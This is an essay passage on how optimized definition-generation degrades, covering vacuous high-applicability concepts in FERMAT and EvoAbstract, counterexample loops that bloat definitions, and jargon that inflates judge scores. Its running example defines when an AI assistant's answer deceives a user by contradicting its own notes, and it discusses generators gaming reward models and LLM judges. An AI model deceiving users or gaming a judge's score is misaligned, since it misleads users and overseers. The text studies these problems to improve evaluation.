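Making a definition apply to more instances can make it less useful for telling them apart. If a condition holds for a share *p* of the instances, it distinguishes a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs drawn at random from them. This share rises until *p* = 0.5 and then falls, reaching zero for a condition that always holds, such as "*n* = *n*". Distinguishing instances is only part of what makes a concept useful (primes are more fruitful than even numbers, though "prime" distinguishes fewer pairs), but a concept that applies to every instance cannot be used to sort them.

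HR also prefers concepts with short construction histories. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, later tested a version of this measure called comprehensibility, which is one divided by the number of steps needed to construct a concept. This preference is reasonable because people have to understand the results, but it favours the concepts a program started with and those one step away. If equality is a starting concept, setting its two inputs equal gives "*n* = *n*" in a single step, for a score of 1. One route to primality goes through addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors, so primality scores at most 0.2 by that route. Both measures therefore rank "*n* = *n*" above "*n* is prime".

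The older discovery programs differed in whether they favored high applicability. AM and GT tried to generate more examples of any concept that had few. If that failed, GT discarded the concept and AM gave it a low score. HR had a parsimony measure that gave higher scores to concepts with small tables of data, and hence low applicability. Graffiti discarded conjectures about a user's chosen type of graph if they also held for a wider type. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might rate the concept of an even prime as uninteresting because it has only one example, while another rates it as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only one. They conclude that the right use of applicability depends on the context.

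### FERMAT and EvoAbstract

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested several of HR's measures in FERMAT, an environment in which a program builds a mathematical theory. The program starts with a few concepts, such as zero, equality and the successor function, which adds one to a number. At each step it can apply one of nine rules for making definitions or four rules for making conjectures, or call an automated prover. A measure of interestingness scores the existing definitions and the possible results of the next step, and the program favours those with high scores. The program earns one point for each item it produces from a list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures. Most of these come from an introductory number theory textbook, and a few are famous open conjectures. A separate list of 67 items covers arithmetic in a finite field, in this case a number system with 27 elements.

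EvoAbstract searches for better measures. A language model writes candidate measures as short programs, and FERMAT runs each one to count the listed items it leads to. The model then gets some of the best programs and writes new variants. Every eight rounds, a model also extracts reusable code from the high scorers and adds it to a library. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared EvoAbstract with FunSearch, a similar earlier method without a library, and with 64 measures that GPT-4o wrote without feedback. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second episode for three sets of starting concepts.

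| Measure | Zero, successor, equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Hand-made measures, equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
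| FunSearch, best program | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract, best program | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

(Parsimony here means having few inputs, not a small table of data as in HR. The equal-weights row also includes productivity, which counts a concept's later uses.)

Applicability does little better than random choice. Comprehensibility is clearly the best of the hand-made measures, and combining it with the others makes it worse. Its advantage seems to come from the early stages, when the listed items within reach are also simple. When the program starts with basic arithmetic instead of just zero, successor and equality, it finds only 0.3 more items per episode with comprehensibility, compared with 12 to 14 more with the evolved measures. Tsoukalas and colleagues also think that comprehensibility alone can't scale to more complex concepts, because the number of possible constructions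 grows so quickly.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that some of the best evolved measures gave far too much weight to "equals", which filled the theories with redundant or vacuous statements. It is easy to form empty statements with equality, even though the concept itself excludes most pairs of numbers and the program needs it early on. FERMAT blocks a few of these statements by hand, such as "*P* if and only if *P*", but many others remain.

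The code of the evolved measures also shows how a measure can come to favor vacuous concepts. EvoAbstract's best program for the smallest starting set includes a term for "example balance", the number of positive examples divided by one plus the number of negative examples. Despite its name, this term is highest when every example is positive. With 100 known instances, it is 0.33 for "*n* is prime", 0.98 for "*n* is even" and 100 for "*n* = *n*". The term's weight is only 0.05, but if uncapped it would add 5 points to the score of "*n* = *n*" and about 0.05 to that of "*n* is even".

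FunSearch's best program for the same starting set has a better-behaved term, proportional to 2 log(1 + *E*) + log(1 + *N*) when the total number of instances is fixed, where *E* and *N* are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 100 instances, the term peaks at 67 positive examples and then declines. So a score can reward generality without being highest for a concept that covers everything. But there is no reason to think that two thirds is the right share for every purpose, and deceptive answers may be a small minority in a real log.

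### Rediscovery is also a proxy

The number of listed items found is itself only a proxy for how good a theory is. The program gets no points for a valuable concept that isn't on the list, or for "*n* = *n*". It loses no points for vacuous statements, which only use up some of its 60 seconds, so a measure can score well while filling a theory with them.

The list also contains deliberate duplicates. A program can construct "even" as "divisible by two" or as "the double of some number", and the list includes redundant versions like these so that the program gets credit for either one. This gives the search a smoother signal, but the count of items found can exceed the number of distinct ideas. Even with duplicates counted, the best average was about 24 items, only 13% of the list, and the program had difficulty finding the listed conjectures.

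Textbook items are still a sensible choice for a first experiment, because mathematicians have already found them worth teaching. But it is a mistake to treat success at rediscovering them as evidence that a measure will recognize good new concepts. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, argue that a system for autonomous discovery should select a small number of its proposals as discoveries, and that independent criteria, including human evaluation, should validate the selection.

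### Conceptual stretching and concept creep

Human researchers also overextend concepts. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori called this conceptual stretching in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), the standard source on the problem. After the Second World War, comparative politics had to cover many newly independent states in Asia and Africa. Scholars often made concepts developed for Western countries fit these states by letting the concepts become vague. Suppose "political participation" means freely taking part in politics. If a scholar starts counting attendance at compulsory rallies, the concept covers more countries, but earlier findings about why people participate may no longer apply.

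Sartori wanted scholars to make the trade-off explicit by removing a defining property to cover more cases, or adding one to cover fewer. Mair (2008) describes removing a property as lightening a concept so that it can travel farther. In the example, the scholar could drop "freely" and study attendance at political events, giving up any claims that depended on people having a choice. If the scholar stretched the concept instead, they would keep those claims but lose the support for them. In *Comparing and Miscomparing*, Sartori (1991) complained about "cat-dogs", nonexistent aggregates whose members are too different for any law-like generalization to hold.

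In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced a related term, "concept creep", for the gradual widening of psychology's concepts of harm, such as trauma, bullying and prejudice, to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. Bullying, for example, used to mean repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful child. Researchers later applied the concept to adults at work and to online behaviour, and some no longer required the aggression to be repeated or intentional.

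Widening a definition is sometimes justified, however. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, note that scholars commonly need to adapt their categories when they extend a model to new cases. They also argue that Sartori's rules suit categories whose members all share the same defining properties. The members of some useful categories resemble one another only in overlapping ways, and a scholar who applied the rules strictly might abandon such a category too early. Haslam also allows that concept creep can have benefits, such as drawing attention to harm that people used to ignore. If cruel online messages hurt a child in much the same way as bullying at school, there is a good reason to extend the concept of bullying to include them.

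So the breadth of a concept doesn't settle whether someone has overextended it. Checking which claims people made with the old concept are still true of the new one is more informative. Stretched concepts usually still exclude a great deal, and none of these authors measured the effect of optimizing a score, so the human cases illustrate only a drift toward definitions that exclude nothing.

### Why "group" is not an empty concept

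In algebra, a group is a set with an operation ∗ that combines any two elements into an element of the set and satisfies three axioms. The operation is associative, which means that (*a* ∗ *b*) ∗ *c* = *a* ∗ (*b* ∗ *c*). There is an identity element, which leaves every element it combines with unchanged. Every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The integers form a group under addition, and so do the rotations of a square and the ways of reordering a deck of cards. The concept of a group is very general and one of the most fruitful in mathematics, so a test that rejected every general concept would be a bad one.

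The definition of a group is general in the sense that it has instances in many different subjects, but it still excludes nearly all candidates. The integers are not a group under subtraction, because (5 − 3) − 1 = 1 while 5 − (3 − 1) = 3. They are not a group under multiplication either, because 2 has no inverse among the integers. A set of three elements has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible operations, and only 3 of them make the set a group. For four elements, 16 out of about 4.3 billion do. In a database of all operations on three elements, "group" would have an applicability of about 0.00015, while "set with an operation" would have an applicability of 1.

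These exclusions make theorems possible. Starting from the group axioms, HR conjectured that only the identity satisfies *a* ∗ *a* = *a*, and a theorem prover confirmed it. The proof combines both sides with the inverse of *a*, which leaves *a* on the left, by all three axioms, and the identity on the right. The theorem fails for the integers under multiplication, where the identity is 1 but 0 × 0 = 0 as well. The definition of a group excludes this structure because 0 has no inverse.

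No vacuous concept can have a theorem like this. If everything satisfies a definition, then whatever is true of all its instances is true of everything. A vacuous concept can still score high on Carnap's count of universal statements, because trivial variations inflate its count as easily as they do for *piscis*. A count restricted to statements that are true of a concept's instances but not of everything would give "*n* = *n*" a score of zero.

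### The exclusion test

The exclusion test asks researchers to name two things:

1. cases that the definition rules out, among those they want to sort;
2. a claim that holds only because it rules them out, so that it is true of the cases the definition covers and false of some that it excludes.

The starting definition of deception excludes the answer with the wrong year for a treaty, because the assistant's notes had the same wrong year. Two claims depend on this exclusion. The first is that a reviewer can find evidence against any deceptive answer in the log itself, whereas the treaty error would require an outside source. This follows directly from the definition. The second is that better reference material will reduce honest mistakes but not deceptive answers, since an assistant that is deceiving a user already relies on the opposite of what it tells them. This claim is more interesting,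 and it might turn out to be false. The definition based on affecting beliefs supports neither claim, because it puts both kinds of answer in the same class.

The researchers should choose the cases before they see the winning definition. Otherwise, somebody could defend it on the grounds that it excludes outputs nobody reads, even though that doesn't help sort the answers users did read. The choice of cases also explains why "whole number" is a useful concept even though it excludes nothing in a study of whole numbers. The concept defines the study's subject, and nobody uses it to tell whole numbers apart.

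Another defence is that deception comes in degrees and every output is deceptive to some extent. *The cube theory of partially grasped concepts* discusses the danger that a concept defined on a spectrum becomes insignificant if even minimal cases fit it. A graded definition can still pass the exclusion test if some answers score close to zero and some claim holds only for high-scoring ones.

Excluding cases is not enough. Suppose the generator adds a condition, so that an output is deceptive if it affects a belief and contains an even number of words. This excludes about half of all answers, and a definition tells the most pairs apart when it excludes half. It also supports a claim that is true of the answers it covers and false of the others, since only the covered answers have an even number of words. But the claim also has to matter for the definition's purpose, which here is to decide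 what remedy an answer calls for, and the number of words has no bearing on that.

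## Definitions that grow longer without becoming more accurate

Researchers might try to rule out empty definitions by scoring each one on how well it holds up against counterexamples. A counterexample can show that a definition includes too much or too little, so "affects somebody's belief" would fail at once. But the easiest way to answer an objection is to add a clause about it, and after enough objections the definition can become a list of the cases that critics happened to raise.

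A critic could find a real fault in the starting definition of deception. Under this definition, an answer is deceptive if the assistant relied on the opposite of that answer anywhere in the log. Suppose the assistant notes that a file is missing, then finds it and tells the user that it exists. This answer would wrongly count as deceptive. So would the answer "200 lines" if the assistant first noted that a report had 198 lines, a colleague added two, and the assistant checked again before telling the user.

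The critic could also raise weaker objections. The notes may put a journey at 29.6 minutes while the answer says 30, but users take such figures as approximate. Or the assistant may call a question interesting when its notes call it routine, but users rarely believe such courtesies, so the definition already excludes them. If the loop adds a clause for each objection, it produces this:

> An answer by an AI assistant is deceptive if and only if it presents as true a claim that the assistant treats as false elsewhere in the same log, in a setting where the user is likely to believe it, unless the assistant corrected its notes before answering, somebody changed the file after the assistant wrote its note, the claim differs from the notes only by rounding, or the claim is a courtesy.

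The patched definition has a perfect record on the four objections, even though only two of them revealed a fault.

### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald ran a loop of this kind on ten nouns and ten verbs. In 120 mixed chains of 50 rounds each, every step used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, chosen at random. In another 120 chains of 10 rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs. In half of the chains of each type, the models saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, and in the other half only the current definition. The models were told not to repair a definition by changing the concept, trivializing the definition or merely listing exceptions.

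Opus 4.5 also judged the counterexamples. It accepted those that showed the definition was too broad or too narrow, and rejected those that the definition already classified correctly or that were confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant.

In the mixed chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its rated accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its rated conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Seeing the history made little difference. Despite the instructions, the longer definitions increasingly read like lists of special cases.

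Valid counterexamples became rarer as the definitions were revised, but almost all of the improvement in rated accuracy came in the first two rounds. A survival score equal to the share of objections that fail would have risen from 52% to 91%, and for most of the run it would have measured the critic's difficulty in finding valid counterexamples, not the definition's quality. The score would also be poor for comparing concepts. In the Opus chains, 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" were valid, compared with 12% for "mistake", and such differences were fairly consistent from chain to chain.

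Opus 4.5 was a better critic than the mixed group, but its objections also got worse in later rounds. It judged 69% of its own counterexamples from the first round valid, 42 to 50% from the next two, and 17 to 30% from the last five.

Even these figures are probably too high. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from early and middle rounds of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Individual raters disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. One counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted it, partly on the supposed authority of developmental psychologists, but four of the five raters didn't think such play was a game.

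The human raters also disagreed among themselves. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. So Opus ranked the objections about as well as a person would, but accepted far too many of them.

The definitions gained fewer than two words per round on average, so many repairs must have reworded or replaced conditions rather than only adding them. Drucker and Mahowald tracked these changes in the Opus chains by having a model list 12 to 16 possible conditions for each concept and check which ones each definition contained. For "expert", the requirement to understand principles, rather than just have knowledge, appeared or disappeared about four times in a ten-round chain. Giving up resentment, however, was a stable part of the definition of "to forgive". When a condition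 keeps appearing and disappearing, some repairs are undoing earlier ones, and the loop can return to where it started even though each step looks like progress.

The study's main weakness is that its accuracy ratings come from Opus alone, on a coarse five-point scale. The human raters judged only counterexamples, so nobody has confirmed that accuracy levelled off. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality. If Opus did so, it would have overrated the later definitions, and their accuracy may have fallen. The study also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that people would do better over the same number of rounds. Since the ratings didn't guide the repairs or train the models, the experiment shows only the effect of repeated repair, not how much worse the definitions would get under optimization pressure.

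### Why later repairs stop helping

Definitions that grow longer without becoming more accurate are mainly a case of extremal Goodhart. While a definition is short and crude, most objections to it are sound, so answering them improves it. Later, most objections are spurious, and answering them no longer reliably makes the definition more accurate.

A simple model shows how the same procedure can help at first and do harm later. Suppose that repairing a real fault improves accuracy by *g*, that a repair prompted by a spurious objection reduces it by *h*, and that a share *v* of objections are valid. The expected change per round is

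*vg* − (1 − *v*)*h*,

which is positive only if *v* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*). If a spurious repair does a quarter as much harm as a real one does good, the break-even point is 20%. At the 48% validity of the first round, the expected gain is 0.35*g*. At 9%, there is an expected loss of 0.14*g*. If people are right to accept only about half as many objections as Opus does, the loop reaches the break-even point much sooner than Opus's ratings suggest.

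The process resembles overfitting, in which a statistical model is so flexible that it fits both the pattern in its data and the errors. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph and still predict new points badly. Similarly, a definition with a clause for every objection can accommodate the mistaken objections too. In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) warns philosophers about "fool's counterexamples", which look like real counterexamples but aren't.

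Revising a definition to fit known cases is not a mistake in itself. Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known data is defective only when nothing guards against overfitting. One guard would be to have a person confirm each objection before the generator repairs the definition. This would prevent many spurious repairs, but the generator could still answer a sound objection with a narrow exception, a response Drucker and Mahowald often saw.

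### Monster-barring and discovery

Mathematicians have also had to distinguish an exception made to save a claim from a condition that improves it. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retells the history of one conjecture as a classroom dialogue. It states that every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces such as a cube or pyramid, satisfies

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2,

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

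A pupil points out that a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra. When the class finds that two pyramids joined along an edge give 3, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. A picture frame gives 0, so Delta adds a condition about how planes cut through a polyhedron. A classmate complains that the concept seems to have "as many 'hidden' clauses as there are counterexamples". He has already suggested that Delta simply define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would make the conjecture impossible to refute but leave nothing to investigate. The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring and says its redefinitions are always ad hoc.

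In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta tries listing the exceptions openly, limiting the conjecture to polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". The class then considers a small cube on top of a larger one, which has none of these features but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

The teacher looks for the step where the proof of the conjecture fails. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were made of rubber. This is impossible for the picture frame, so the teacher makes it a condition of the theorem that the surface can be stretched flat. This condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined pyramids. The cube on top of a cube meets it but fails at a later step, because the face around the small cube is a ring, and a single cut from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two. The teacher therefore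 adds the condition that any cut across a face, from edge to edge, must divide it in two.

These conditions also cover new cases. A globe with a political map drawn on it satisfies them, provided that no country or sea is ring-shaped, though nobody would have called it a polyhedron before. The teacher's conditions explain why the formula holds where it does, whereas Delta's clauses only exclude counterexamples.

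A definition of deception has no proof behind it, but there is reason to expect it to work because an assistant that is deceiving a user tells them one thing while relying on another. In the cases of the missing file and the growing report, the assistant no longer relied on its old note when it answered. So the definition needs to say that the assistant treats a claim as false if it relies on the opposite in its *latest* notes or actions on the matter. This condition replaces two clauses of the patched definition and covers cases no critic raised, such as a meeting that moved or a price that changed.

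Some clauses that began as replies to objections are worth keeping. Lakatos notes that Delta's definition of a polyhedron as a surface became a theoretical definition once mathematicians were studying surfaces in their own right. A pupil in his dialogue also defends Delta, arguing that the critics had stretched the concept and Delta was only spelling out what everybody had originally meant by it. Stating a familiar concept exactly may require a long definition.

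A better sign is whether a condition proves useful beyond the problem that prompted it. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes rules from Lakatos, including one to check whether a new concept also occurs in the proofs of other theorems. *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Currie, 1979) describes a condition found by studying a failed proof. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had claimed that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous. Niels Henrik Abel knew of a counterexample and restricted the claim to functions that can be written as power series, which excluded many functions for which the theorem is true. Philipp Seidel examined Cauchy's proof and found the missing condition, uniform convergence. It requires that for any margin of error, however small, there is a stage in the sequence after which every function is within that margin of the limit at every point.

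Usefulness in proofs can't be the only standard for definitions. In *Justifying definitions in mathematics* (2009), Werndl studied definitions of randomness and identified three other common ways mathematicians justify definitions. Currie also complains that Lakatos gives no criterion for telling interesting extensions of a concept from merely vexatious ones, and doubts that a general criterion exists.

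### Testing clauses on unseen cases

Researchers can still check whether a clause helps by applying the definition with and without it to cases that played no part in any repair, and looking only at the answers whose classification changes. The principle is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, the nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Herschel held that a hypothesis devised to explain known facts must also predict successfully before anyone accepts it.

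Here are invented results for 400 answers from new test sessions, half of them deceptive and half honest. Each row shows the effect of one change to the starting definition.

| Change | Answers reclassified | Now right | Now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Except if the assistant corrected its notes | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Except if somebody changed the file | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Except for rounding | 5 | 0 | 5 |
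| Except for courtesies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use only the latest notes or actions | 21 | 20 | 1 |

The rounding clause is harmful because it excuses an assistant that reports a 0.4% failure rate as zero. The clause about courtesies has no effect, and researchers should remove it because every extra clause makes the definition harder to apply. The condition about the latest notes corrects more answers than the two narrow clauses it replaces, as one would expect if it identifies their common cause.

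A clause that changes only a few answers can look good by chance. If it is as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, it will still get three out of three right one time in eight. With ten such clauses, each changing three answers, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 74%. A clause that changes none of the 400 answers may be intended for a rare kind of deception. If that kind would be serious, the researchers should stage new sessions to test the clause before they delete it. They should vary the details, and ideally the person who designs the sessions shouldn't have seen the clause. To test the clause about changed files, for example, they could include calendars and price lists that change partway through a session. If the clause works only for files, it is too narrow.

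## New technical terms that add no content

Checking a definition on unseen cases exposes clauses that make it sort answers worse. It doesn't expose a revision that changes only the wording and leaves the sorting as it was. Suppose the judge rates definitions for rigour, and after some rounds the generator has turned the sound definition of deception into this:

> An answer *a* in a log *L* is deceptive if and only if it exhibits assertoric-doxastic divergence under credal uptake, that is, if and only if there is a claim *p* such that *p* ∈ A(*a*), ¬*p* ∈ D(*L*) and U(*a*, *p*) = 1. Here A(*a*) is the assertoric content of *a*, the set of claims it presents as true. D(*L*) is the doxastic residue of *L*, the set of claims on which the assistant's latest notes or actions rely. U(*a*, *p*) is 1 if the user is likely to believe *p* in that setting and 0 otherwise.

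The symbol ∈ means "is a member of" and ¬ means "not". A researcher who works through the symbols will sort every answer the same way as before.

Jargon inflation is the addition of technical terms or formal notation that don't help anyone prove, predict or distinguish anything. It resembles the pursuit of exactness, but it doesn't add the rules for using a concept that Carnap's exactness requires. The letter *T* would add nothing to the concept of warmth without rules for reading a thermometer. The symbol U looks like a measurement, but the only rule for finding its value is to ask whether the user is likely to believe the claim, which the plain definition already required.

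### Where technical vocabulary comes from

Adding technical terms to raise a fruitfulness score is an example of causal Goodhart. When a concept is fruitful, people use it often enough that it becomes useful to give it a short name, a symbol and names for its special cases. Mathematicians speak of subgroups and quotient groups because they prove so many theorems about groups. If a judge has learned what established concepts look like, this vocabulary also raises the score. But adding vocabulary does little to make a concept more fruitful, except that good notation helps people who already have something to say with it.

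Suppose 80 of 100 fruitful concepts have a technical vocabulary, and 20 of 100 unfruitful ones do. A judge who sees such a vocabulary is right to put the chance that the concept is fruitful at 80%. If a generator then gives all 200 concepts a technical vocabulary, the judge will still say 80% for each, but only half are fruitful. The cue was reliable only while nobody was adding it to impress the judge. A generator trained on the judge's scores may learn to add it systematically, which would make this adversarial Goodhart too.

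### Nonsense mathematics and irrelevant neuroscience

Some human readers respond to this cue. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online with postgraduate degrees and experience reading research reports. Each read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and nothing in either abstract could correspond to its symbols. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

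| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is small compared with the variation between participants, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may have protected people against it, though Eriksson notes that the groups could differ in other ways.

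In an earlier study, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested explanations with irrelevant neuroscience added. One item was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know. The good explanation was that people mistakenly project their own knowledge onto others, and the bad one merely restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* says that such additions mostly translated the description into neuroscientific terms, which makes them much like jargon inflation.

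*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024) summarizes the original results. Novices (81), neuroscience students (22) and experts (48) all preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it made good explanations less satisfying to them.

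The effect has mostly held up. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found in experiments that irrelevant neuroscience raised college students' ratings of both good and circular explanations, while brain images had no additional effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. In their own online study, 430 people with backgrounds ranging from no high school diploma to a neuroscience professorship rated explanations of 18 phenomena. The neuroscience raised ratings mostly among the less expert participants.

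Their classroom results differed from the online ones. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 undergraduates each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's (−0.04 to 0.07). The discrepancy between the studies may reflect the choice of phenomenon, since ratings in the online study varied about as much between phenomena as between good and bad explanations.

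These experiments are imperfect evidence about technical terms. The additions also made the explanations longer, although Väth and colleagues report that several studies have ruled out length as the whole cause. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a study in which any reference to the brain was enough to produce the effect, even without neuroscience jargon, so some of the appeal may come from the prestige of neuroscience.

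### A name for a tendency

In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and the chorus applauds. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether such a name makes an explanation more satisfying. In one of the study's stories, Randy takes a painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that he did this because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read the same explanation, but with the tendency named "Depathapy", a word that Giffin and colleagues had invented and used for four different patterns of behaviour.

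The 160 participants rated the explanation 4.40 out of 7 on average with the name and 3.40 without it. When given the name, they also thought it more likely that another person with the tendency would behave the same way (5.31 against 4.29), although the name added no information about other people. So they expected a named concept to support generalizations, which is roughly what Carnap meant by fruitfulness.

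In a second experiment, both versions called the tendency a "condition", and the gap in satisfaction was still 0.8 points. In a third, both versions also stated that the condition caused the behaviour, and the gap shrank to about 0.3 points. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads people to infer an underlying cause.

Hemmatian and Sloman found in *Explaining without Information* that people rated explanations as less natural and less comprehensive when the label was not in common use. A newly coined term might therefore do better than no term but worse than an established one.

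In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to find out when jargon makes explanations more satisfying despite making them harder to understand. They found that laypeople assume the jargon fills gaps in an incomplete explanation. The inflated ratings of poor explanations fell when people tried to produce their own explanations. Judges of definitions could similarly restate each definition in plain words before rating it.

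### Do language-model judges reward jargon?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human and model preferences for chat responses that differed in features such as jargon, vagueness and length. Reward models, which learn to predict what people will prefer and often supply the score for training other models, departed furthest from human preferences on jargon and vagueness, with miscalibration above 50% on both. Language models acting as judges departed furthest on length and vagueness. A loop that trains its generator on a reward model may therefore be more likely to add needless jargon than one that only uses a language model to rate its output.

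Other work on judges has concentrated on different biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested six, including biases towards longer answers and the majority's opinion, but not towards technical wording. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models favoured longer answers while another favoured shorter ones, so a bias towards jargon may also vary between models. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges favour jargon in definitions.

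Researchers could easily test their own judge by writing pairs of definitions with the same content, one in plain words and one in jargon, and having the judge rate each separately. Both versions cover exactly the same cases, so if the judge consistently rates the jargon higher, the wording is raising the score. The plain and inflated definitions of deception would make one such pair.

### Constructs in psychology

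In psychology, people produce concepts under pressure to publish something new. Psychologists use measures such as questionnaires to study theoretical concepts such as self-esteem, which they call constructs. A new construct with its own questionnaire is a visible contribution, even if researchers didn't need the construct.

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do. The British Psychological Society's *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* reports that one database identifies at least 15 different tests as a "job satisfaction scale", though they may probe different aspects of it. A reader who treats their results as interchangeable commits the jingle fallacy. Lilienfeld and Strother (2020) write that psychologists rarely question the assumption that a measure's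 name reliably reveals its content. The jangle fallacy is closer to jargon inflation, because a new name can make an old construct look like a discovery.

*A Fragmented Field* combined two American Psychological Association databases covering 30 years of research. It found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year, that most measures are used very few times, and that the field is becoming more fragmented. We would expect this pattern if academic rewards encouraged needless terms, but the counts don't establish that they do. A measure may be rarely used because it suits an unusual population, and the counts don't distinguish new constructs from old ones under new names. To distinguish them, researchers would have to check whether the new measure predicts anything that the old one doesn't.

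Jargon can also lose authors readers. *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021) examined 21,486 articles on cave research, a field that draws on many disciplines, and found that papers with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations. None of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title, according to the New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021). Papers full of jargon may be about narrower topics, so this correlation doesn't show that rewording them would get them more citations. But it suggests that a score based on citations could favour plain wording, even where a judge reading the same definitions would favour jargon.

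### Eliminability and non-creativity

Good technical terms can look as dispensable as bad ones. Logicians have traditionally required two things of a definition that introduces a new term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) states both precisely. Let *L* be the language before the new term, with its rules of proof, and let *L*⁺ be *L* with the term and its definition added.

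- The definition is eliminable if, for every statement in *L*⁺, there is a statement in *L* that is provably equivalent to it in *L*⁺.
- The definition is non-creative, or conservative, if every statement of *L* that is provable in *L*⁺ is already provable in *L*.

A definition must always let people do without the new term, and adding the term must not let them prove anything new in the old vocabulary. Suppose someone calls a number *x* "middling" if and only if *x* is greater than *y* and less than 10. The definition doesn't fix *y*, so 5 is middling if we take *y* = 3 and not middling if we take *y* = 7. This is a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. Replacing *y* with 3 removes the contradiction, and the definition then meets both requirements.

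A creative definition can be harder to spot in ordinary prose. Suppose researchers define an assistant's "deceptive core" as the component that produces all its deceptive answers. They can then infer from the definition alone that a single component produces them all, which is a substantial claim about the assistant. The standard rule is to prove that exactly one thing fits a description before naming "the" thing that fits it. Participants who inferred a common cause from the word "Depathapy" made a similar unsupported inference.

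A perfectly good definition therefore adds no new truths about the old subject matter. Mathematicians could prove every theorem about groups by writing out the axioms each time. What they would lose is economy. Suppose a term is *t* words long, its definition is *d* words long, and people use it *n* times. Writing out the definition each time takes *nd* words. Using the term takes *nt* words, plus about *d* + *t* to introduce it, so it saves words if

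*n*(*d* − *t*) > *d* + *t*.

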